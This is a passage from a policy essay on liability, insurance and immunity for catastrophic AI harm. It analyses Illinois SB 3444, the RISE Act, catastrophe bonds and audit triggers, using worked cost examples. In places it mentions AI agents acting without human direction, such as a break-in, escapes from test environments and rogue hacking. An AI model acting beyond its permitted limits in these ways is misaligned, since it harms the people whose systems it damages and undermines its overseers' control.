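His conclusion still matters for the choice of remedy. If competition is the bigger problem, raising the amount a developer could lose may change little by itself. A remedy would work better if it also gave someone who isn't competing the power to block a dangerous release.

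### What developers can insure in 2026

Most businesses' ordinary liability policies probably still cover AI, because insurers wrote the wording before generative AI became common. But CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 American insurers applied that year to exclude AI from future policies. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

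Insurers struggle to price AI risk because they have few past losses to learn from and can't see which models a customer uses or whether it has safety controls. Pricing is also difficult because a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers usually rely on claims arriving separately, so that premiums from the many customers without a loss pay for the few with one.

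A few specialists do offer cover. The British insurer CFC added it to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. Newer sellers include Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer. But according to CSIS, the most cover any customer can buy from this market is $25 million to $50 million.

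Frontier developers have very little insurance for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, which is 0.3 percent of a $100 billion harm. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

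Even a large ordinary insurance policy might pay nothing after a catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one accident to far less than the policy's total coverage.

CSIS worries that companies will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Avoiding uninsured AI could make the world somewhat safer, for example if a power company decided not to let an uninsured system run part of the grid. But it wouldn't reduce the risk from a developer testing an experimental model on its own computers, because no customer is there to require insurance.

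### Compulsory insurance and an industry mutual

Texas made its oil and gas producers buy bonds, and small drillers then broke fewer rules. Trout wants lawmakers to make the few companies at the frontier of AI buy insurance against named catastrophes. The policies would have to cover at least $2 billion and could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A developer could not buy its policy from an insurer it owns, known as a captive, because that insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent.

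He argues against a broader rule that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under that rule, he says, insurers would compete to sell the policies, use small claims to work out what to charge, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

Insurers he spoke to would charge annual premiums of about 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. They probably wouldn't sell policies for much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear plant owners did. If the developers refused, the government could make ordinary insurers cover them jointly at a higher price. In either case, one insurer would cover all the frontier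 developers, and they could lend it engineers.

The price of insurance would do little by itself to make a developer safer. Suppose a developer with $20 billion to lose pays $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The test facility halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, so the insurer halves the premium. The developer saves $100 million on the premium and another $100 million in its own expected losses, which together are less than the $300 million the facility costs. An insurer that made the facility a condition of cover would have much more influence, because the developer could not legally operate without a policy.

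But the insurer may not ask for the facility, because it can lose only $2 billion. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save it just $10 million a year in expected payments. The facility would pay for itself only if the insurer had $60 billion at stake, three times the most that any company can insure. So the mandate gives the developer an inspector that, like the developer, can lose far less than the harm a catastrophe would cause. A mutual might demand more because its members would all suffer if one of them ruined the industry's reputation, but they would also pay for whatever it demanded.

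Trout sees another danger in a negligence rule. Courts usually judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does, so a single insurer covering every developer would have a reason to keep the industry's standards low. If standards rose, courts would find more of its customers negligent. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman, who was a law student when he published his proposal, would have the other frontier developers cover the shortfall if one developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money. Each would pay a share based on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already use a similar system when an insurance company fails.

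Suppose the developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm and has four equally risky rivals. Each rival would owe $20 billion. With a 1 percent yearly chance of the catastrophe, that costs each of them $200 million a year on average. If the developer bought the test facility, each rival would save $100 million a year, or $400 million between them. They could pay the full $300 million for the facility and still save money.

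Friedman hopes the rivals would negotiate deals like this. They might agree on outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, or insure each other through an insurer they own together. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

A developer might take more risk if others help pay. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would owe nothing until the developer had lost everything, so its own incentives would stay the same. But he doubts that a law should always wait that long, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a less careful company. Making rivals pay earlier could greatly weaken the developer's incentives. For example, if rivals took over after the first $5 billion, the test facility would save the developer only $25 million a year instead of $100 million. He suggests that rivals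 could lend the money, so that the developer would still pay in the end.

The proposal would make far more money available to victims than any insurance now on sale, since the rivals include some of the richest companies in the world. Its weak point is that rivals may not be able to find out enough to put pressure on each other. OpenAI cannot easily check how Google contains an experimental model, and Google would not want it to. The formula for sharing the bill would not help much either, because it depends on computing power and revenue, so a developer that bought the facility would owe the same share as before. The same disaster could also make the rivals poorer, as it could a guarantor with most of its wealth in AI.

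### Larger penalties for small accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts use small accidents to make developers pay for the risk of large ones. If a model caused harm that the developer could afford to compensate, and the accident suggested that the developer's conduct had also risked something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had money, instead of after a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

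Suppose a careless way of testing models carries a 10 percent chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe to society is $1 billion, but the developer with $20 billion expects to lose only $20 million from it. To make up the other $980 million, a court would have to award $9.8 billion in punitive damages after a $50 million accident. The developer could pay that and would have a strong reason to change how it tests its models.

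The method depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of the $50 million accident were 1 percent, the award would have to be $98 billion, which the developer could not pay. The method would also do nothing about a danger that caused no smaller accidents first, such as a model that helped a criminal make a pathogen on the first attempt.

American law is a serious obstacle. A developer that was merely negligent would usually owe no punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, while the award in the example is 196 times the compensation. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts on each side would offer very different numbers.

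Awards of billions of dollars would also make developers more reluctant to report small accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Weil's approach would therefore work better alongside strict reporting rules that penalize concealment even when nobody sues.

### Catastrophe bonds and government cover

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. The investors' money goes into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays the investors a high rate of interest. If the disaster happens, some or all of the money is used to cover the losses, and the investors don't get that part back. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI, with each developer paying the interest on its own bonds.

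A bond is more secure than a promise from a developer or its rivals, because investors put up the money in advance and a separate company holds it. The money would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. Part of the interest rate could also depend on an independent index of safety practices, so that careless developers paid more.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would ask for 10 to 14 percent interest. At those rates, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most half a percent of a $100 billion harm. AI Frontiers thinks $3 billion to $5 billion of cover is possible within a few years, but that would pay for only 3 to 5 percent of the same harm.

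The market for AI catastrophe bonds may stay small because a disaster that triggered one would probably also bring down AI shares, which make up a large part of many investors' savings. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would cost money, so they would want higher interest on the bonds.

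The bonds also need a rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to decide who was responsible could take years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but a disaster might happen without triggering payment. Paying whenever industry-wide losses passed a set total would avoid arguments about blame, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

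Only a government could cover the largest losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, with private insurance paying first, as in the nuclear industry. Another model is the law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, under which the government pays part of insurers' terrorism losses without charging for the cover in advance.

Free cover would compensate victims but give developers no new reason to take care. Trout would have the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk, which would work like a tax on that risk. In the running example, the developer can't pay $80 billion of the harm, so a fair premium for the 1 percent risk is $800 million a year. Buying the test facility would halve the premium, saving the developer $400 million, and cut its own expected losses by $100 million, so it would buy the facility. No other proposal gives a developer the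 full incentive to take care however large the harm.

Government insurance would work only if the premium fell when a developer became safer. Trout notes that the federal oil spill fund charges a flat tax per barrel, which gives no single company a reason to be careful. A government could easily repeat that mistake with AI by charging every developer the same percentage of revenue. Companies would also lobby for low premiums, and a Congress that wanted AI to spread quickly might agree. Taxpayers would then pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe, and developers would take as much risk as they do now.

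### What happened with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubted in 2025 that liability and insurance would improve AI safety much. They based their doubts on insurance against hacking. As Trout describes their argument, insurers in that market have found it hard to work out how risky each customer is. Premiums tend to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a customer's size and industry, so a customer may save little by improving its security. Insurers also exclude the disasters that worry them most.

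CSIS partly agrees. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check customers' security practices. But CSIS also credits insurers with determining what companies actually did about cybersecurity while Congress failed to pass general rules. Both can be true if insurers got companies to adopt a few basic measures but couldn't tell which companies were well defended.

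Trout replies that insurers don't need precise prices to be useful. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could require certain defences before offering cover. He adds that a government agency would find the danger just as hard to assess.

Differences between frontier AI and cybersecurity support both sides of this argument. An insurer with five frontier developers as customers could keep engineers at each of them, which no cyber insurer could do for thousands of small businesses. But cyber insurers could learn from a steady supply of claims, and an insurer of AI catastrophes would have none. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about, even rare ones. Insurers were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns,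 and they might also be unprepared for the worst AI accident.

An insurer can also save money without making anyone safer, by helping a customer avoid blame for accidents rather than prevent them. For example, it can help the customer keep the right documents and put little in writing. This is often cheaper than prevention, and it would become more attractive if a law protected developers for having the right documents.

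## What would the exceptions in proposed AI laws lead developers to do?

An Illinois Senate bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from lawsuits over the largest AI disasters if they published safety documents and had not been reckless. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026 as an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). The bill stalled in May, but its wording shows in detail how a legislature might trade immunity for promises about safety.

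### Liability that disappears as the harm grows

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would apply to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

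The immunity would therefore cover an epidemic that a criminal engineered with a chatbot's help. It would probably cover a much more destructive version of the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents acted on their own. It would not cover a cyberattack that a person directed with a model's help, however much damage the attack did.

SB 3444 leaves smaller harms under ordinary law. If a model acted alone and seriously injured 99 people, they could sue for negligence or a defective product, but if it seriously injured 100, they could not unless an exception applied. A law that removed a cap on liability whenever an AI system killed more than 100 people would make developers pay in the worst cases, while SB 3444 would excuse them at nearly the same threshold.

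Suppose a developer's agents are damaging computers around the world, and an emergency team could stop the damage at $900 million instead of $1.2 billion. The developer might owe the $900 million under ordinary law, but it would be immune and owe nothing if the damage reached $1.2 billion. A developer that deliberately let the damage grow would probably lose that immunity because it had acted intentionally or recklessly. But the developer would have little financial reason to hire the team in the first place.

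The immunity also encourages developers to risk rare, enormous accidents more strongly than a cap does. A 1 percent yearly chance of doing $100 billion of damage would cost a developer $10 million a year on average under a $1 billion cap, and nothing under SB 3444.

Congress also limited the liability of nuclear plant owners and vaccine makers, but it paired those limits with a way to compensate victims. SB 3444 has no fund for victims.

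### What a developer must do to keep the immunity

A developer loses the immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, did not publish a safety protocol, did not follow the protocol before releasing the model, or did not publish a report on the model at release. Victims could then sue under ordinary law, but they might still have to prove negligence.

The protocol has to summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would concern it, how it protects its models from theft, and whether it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the tests and danger levels itself. It only has to give an "illustrative summary" of what it "may" do if a model reaches one of those levels, which is a hard commitment to break. It can also redact trade secrets and "proprietary information".

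The duty to follow the protocol applies before release. A protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would not clearly lose its immunity. Victims would have to argue that stopping was reckless.

A developer can skip the documents if it does not reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. Because the earlier model must have been evaluated, a developer could not release ten models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and compare each with the untested one before it. But a developer is less likely to foresee a difference if it has not tested the new model.

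Developers could also qualify through commitments to other governments. A developer that had produced a similar protocol would count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It could instead sign an agreement that let a federal agency study its models and publish findings about those it had released. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the European code in 2025, and both agreed in 2024 to let federal researchers test their models, so they might have needed little new work to gain the immunity.

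The European code requires more of developers than the Illinois protocol does, so a developer that followed it would probably be safer. But the Illinois bill requires only that the developer agree to be bound by the code. If the developer then broke the code, European regulators could act against it, but it might still be immune in Illinois. Similarly, the federal route requires the developer to give access for testing but does not require the model to pass.

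A developer that uses one of these routes counts as having complied with the whole subsection that grants the immunity, which includes the recklessness exception. The developer could also argue, then, that signing the agreement protects it even if it was reckless. A court would probably disagree, because signing an agreement cannot satisfy a condition about a person's state of mind, but the victims would have to win that argument first.

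The Illinois bill also accepts compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A developer that lies in the certificate it files about a federal agreement violates the act, but the bill sets no penalty for this.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would create a system for reporting incidents.

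Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, also reports criticism from two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually consider the injurer's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a weak requirement.

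Anthropic's description is too broad, because the bill leaves smaller harms and reckless conduct under ordinary law. Weil's objection fits the bill's text better, since a developer can write much of the protocol to suit itself.

At the April hearing, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that smaller companies struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws and that companies might leave Illinois if its rules were unusually demanding. These concerns are a better argument for one national law than for immunity, and only the largest developers would have qualified for the immunity anyway.

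The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On 22 May 2026 it sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). Bills that return to that committee usually do not advance, though the legislature could revive this one before its term ends in January 2027.

### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower immunity in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from liability for errors its product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and said professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

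The immunity would not protect a developer if a criminal used its model to make a pathogen, or if its agents escaped from a test. It could apply to some large accidents, though. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation and a dam failed, the people downstream might be unable to sue the developer, because the immunity also covers claims by people who are not the engineer's clients. The engineer would remain liable but would have far less money than the developer.

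To qualify, the developer must publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a model card describing its training data, testing and limits. It must also warn professionals about known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. These rules make the documents harder to strip of content than those under SB 3444.

The developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. It would also lose the immunity if it did not update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and the missing update caused harm after that deadline. A missed update is easier to prove than recklessness because the documents are public, but the date of discovery is harder to establish because the developer holds the records.

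The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Congress did not pass it by 1 December 2025, the date it was to take effect.

### What a recklessness exception is worth to a developer

SB 3444 and the RISE Act both rely on exceptions for recklessness to preserve some reason for developers to be careful. The test facility example suggests how strong that reason would be. A developer with $20 billion to lose has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the facility would halve that chance.

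Suppose the developer is immune unless a court finds that it was reckless, and let q be the chance that a court would find this if the developer had skipped the facility. If the developer buys the facility, assume that no court would call it reckless. Skipping the facility then costs the developer, on average,

q × 1% × $20 billion = q × $200 million

a year. Even if a recklessness finding were certain, that is less than the $300 million the facility costs, so the developer never buys it. But suppose another precaution halved the chance just as well and cost $150 million. The developer would buy it if q were above 0.75. Strict liability would not persuade the same developer, because the precaution would save it only $100 million a year in liability.

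| Rule | What skipping the precaution adds to expected yearly losses | Buys it for $150 million? | Buys it for $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | No | No |
| Immunity unless reckless, q = 10% | $20 million | No | No |
| Immunity unless reckless, q = 50% | $100 million | No | No |
| Immunity unless reckless, q = 90% | $180 million | Yes | No |
| Negligence, if victims are certain to prove it | $200 million | Yes | No |

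The exception gives a developer a stronger reason to take a precaution than strict liability does whenever q is larger than the share of the danger that the precaution removes. The facility removes half the danger, so q would have to be above 50 percent. This holds for a developer of any size, including a company with $500 billion to lose. Under the exception, skipping the facility would cost that company q × $1 billion, so it would buy the facility if q were above 30 percent.

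The exception does not have this advantage over negligence, which is close to the rule American courts would apply to many AI cases today. A court that found a developer reckless would also find it negligent, so victims can't have a better chance of proving recklessness than negligence. For the catastrophes it covers, the exception can therefore do no better than a negligence rule.

The value of q is probably low for precautions that the industry has not adopted. Victims would need evidence that staff understood the danger and went ahead anyway, and the developer could reply that its rivals had no such facility either. Under SB 3444, victims would also have to prove that the developer recklessly *caused* the harm. As under a negligence rule, they might be unable to, because the facility would have prevented only half of the catastrophes.

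The burden of proof matters a great deal, and SB 3444 does not specify who bears it. If the developer had to prove that it did not recklessly cause the harm, the even odds would count against it instead. Transocean lost its protection as a shipowner partly because it had to prove that its managers were not at fault. The Illinois bill also leaves open whether a junior engineer's recklessness counts as the developer's. BP avoided punitive damages for the Gulf oil spill because the people at fault were too junior, so the answer could change q a great deal.

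An immune developer would have little reason to hold back a model. With the $150 million precaution, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year, which amounts to $500 million of expected harm a year. If releasing the model would earn $60 million a year after all costs except liability, a developer under strict liability would expect to lose $100 million a year and would not release it. Under the immunity, the developer would release the model unless a court was likely to call the release itself reckless, and society would lose $440 million a year on average.

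### Reasons not to run a test

Recklessness depends on what the developer knew, so a test that reveals a danger can make the developer worse off. Suppose a court would be 10 percent likely to find a developer reckless if the developer had never studied the danger, and 90 percent likely if a test had alarmed the developer's staff and it had gone ahead anyway. The developer with $20 billion can't justify the $300 million facility in either case. Its expected liability is $20 million a year without the test and $180 million a year after an alarming result. Strict liability doesn't have this effect, because the developer owes the same amount whatever it knew.

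Courts can treat a company as reckless if it deliberately avoided learning about an obvious danger. But it is hard to prove why a company did not run a test, especially a new kind that few rivals use, because the company can always plausibly cite time or cost.

The RISE Act's 30-day rule could have a similar effect, since the deadline for a new failure starts when the developer discovers it. A developer that looked less hard for failures would have fewer deadlines to meet.

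Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults that would annoy customers. At the April hearing Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said at least three leading companies had disclosed results suggesting their models might help novices build biological weapons. The companies did so even though plaintiffs could use the results in court, which is evidence that the fear of lawsuits does not stop all testing for dangerous abilities. But an immunity that depended on not knowing about dangers would give developers more reason to avoid finding such results.

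SB 3444 would also require developers to publish a summary of their test results and the steps they took. An honest summary could become the victims' best evidence of recklessness, so a lawyer might advise a developer to describe results vaguely and make the redactions the bill permits.

Two changes would reduce this problem. A legislature could remove immunity for dangers the developer should have known about, as American law does for shipowners, though that would bring the exception close to a negligence rule. It could also penalize developers for missing evidence. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would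 have hurt the developer's case.

### Cheap documents and care that stops at the standard

Exceptions that apply when documents are missing would mainly lead developers to publish those documents. That has some value, since outsiders can compare a published plan with what a company does. But SB 3444 requires a protocol without requiring any particular level of safety, so a developer could meet the requirement and still cut expensive precautions, as the chemical plants did after *Bestfoods*.

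The bill would discourage specific promises. If a developer's protocol promised the $300 million facility, the developer would lose its immunity by failing to build it before release, even without proof of recklessness. A developer that promised only to "consider appropriate containment" could skip the facility and stay protected. Companies that intended to be careful might still make the specific promise, but they would take on a legal risk that rivals with vaguer protocols avoided.

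The RISE Act requires documents as rigorous as those of "industry peers". This would stop one company from falling far behind the others, but if every developer did less testing, the standard would fall too. Trout raised a similar worry about a single insurer that would benefit from low industry standards.

A developer that had taken enough precautions to avoid a finding of recklessness would also have no legal reason to take more. A negligence rule has the same weakness, but its standard is higher, so the developer would have to take more precautions to meet it.

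Under the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself protect a developer, and a court could find a model defective even if it matched the state of the art. This would give developers a reason to exceed the published standard. But they would also be less sure how much care was enough, which might lead cautious companies to withhold useful products.

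### Which trigger to choose

Legislators could base an exception on the developer's state of mind, on a specific act, or on the result of an independent audit. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act uses audits.

| Trigger | When anyone would know | Dangers it covers | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | After a trial, perhaps years after the harm | Any, including ones the legislature did not foresee | Avoid tests and written warnings |
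| Specific act, such as missing a reporting deadline | Often at once | Only those on the list | Do the minimum that satisfies the wording |
| Failed audit | Before any harm, if the audit comes in time | Those the auditor looks for | Choose a lenient auditor, or change practices between audits |

The oil spill cap combines two of these triggers, since either gross negligence or breaking a federal safety rule removes it. That combination would work for AI only if a regulator had written safety rules for developers. If the only rules were the developer's own protocol, the specific-act trigger would depend on how much the developer chose to commit to in it.

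Exceptions for specific acts also need careful drafting to avoid the problem in *Cherryland*. An exception that applied whenever a model escaped its test environment would cancel the immunity even for developers that had taken every reasonable step to contain it. An exception for failing to report an escape within 72 hours would avoid this and discourage concealment.

An audit could narrow the developer's information advantage. Suppose an auditor would notice the missing facility 80 percent of the time, and a failed audit would make the developer strictly liable for any catastrophe. Skipping the facility would then cost a developer with $20 billion an average of $160 million a year. The developer would pay for a $150 million precaution but still not for the $300 million facility. Even if the auditor always noticed, the average cost of skipping it would rise only to $200 million a year, because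 the developer can't lose more money than it has.

A fine for failing the audit avoids that limit, since the developer pays it before any catastrophe. In the same example, a fine of about $175 million a year for skipping the facility would be enough to make the developer buy it. But the developer usually pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business may be reluctant to issue a report that leads to a fine. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing or licensing the auditors.

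### Proposals to make developers liable

Many of the recent federal proposals would increase what developers owe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Immunity removes more of the pressure on developers if a government relies on lawsuits instead of regulation. Makers of emergency vaccines have immunity, but they still have to satisfy the FDA.

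Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough for this role. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person and leave nobody liable. SB 3444 would offer immunity for this kind of conduct once the harm was large enough.

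Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and users of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Accounts of the bill's liability standard differ. Before introducing it, Hawley described liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. Victims could meet that standard much more easily. At a Senate hearing the day before the bill was introduced, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

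The draft CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That matters for catastrophes because most victims would not be the developer's customers.

The most direct opposite of SB 3444 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, another template for state legislatures. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including those that kill at least 100 people, do more than $1 billion of property damage, or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would therefore face a stricter rule once deaths reached 100, the point at which SB 3444 would give them immunity. The institute compares frontier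 AI with blasting and handling toxic chemicals, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

If several developers had worked on a model, for example if one released it and another gave it new abilities, victims could collect full damages from any of them that could pay. That developer would then have to recover the others' shares. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The template would also void contracts that made customers reimburse the developer.

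Under the proposed rule, anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over building or releasing models would also count as a developer. This could make a parent company, and perhaps an executive, liable, while passive investors and lenders would stay protected. The rule would partly make up for the lack of a guarantor. Like the rule in *Bestfoods*, however, it would let a parent avoid liability by leaving safety decisions to a subsidiary, even if the parent would make better ones.

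Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The template also does not require insurance or a minimum level of assets, so the developer with $20 billion still would not buy the test facility. The developer would, however, be more likely to hold back a dangerous model that earned little.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. It would let a business that deploys a system ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Businesses that might be sued would then have a reason to check whether the developer could pay. This would help little if a system contributed to an epidemic without any business customer being involved.

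### Direct regulation, and what Illinois enacted instead

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had published no text by 14 September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that broke the duty.

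The power to block a release does not depend on how much money the developer has, so it could stop a model that the developer would profit from releasing under any liability rule. The developer would have most of the information the government needs to use this power well. Senator Marsha Blackburn's separate draft would also impose a duty of care, but to protect users (Office of Senator Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*).

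Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published another draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would also have to follow their plans and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

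Maximum fines over a full year would total $365 million, more than the facility's $300 million cost. The fines could therefore persuade even the $20 billion developer to buy the facility, if each day without one counted as a violation and the developer expected the government to enforce the rule. The developer would again have a reason to leave the facility out of its plan. If SB 3444 were already law, passing the federal act would probably end the Illinois immunity, which lapses once federal law imposes overlapping requirements.

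Illinois passed a different law, SB 315, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. The largest developers must then publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and must report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Illinois will also require yearly audits by independent third parties, which California and New York do not.

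Within weeks of SB 3444 stalling, Illinois legislators had passed stronger disclosure rules without granting immunity, and the company that had asked for immunity supported them. This weakens an argument that supporters of SB 3444 could have made, that immunity was needed to get developers to publish their safety plans.

The penalties in SB 315 are too small to make a developer buy an expensive precaution. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is 1 percent of the yearly cost of the test facility. The audits could have more effect through the courts. If an auditor warned a developer about a danger in writing and the developer ignored it, victims could use the warning as evidence. A developer that passes its audit could still lose a negligence suit, so it has a reason to do more than the auditor asks.
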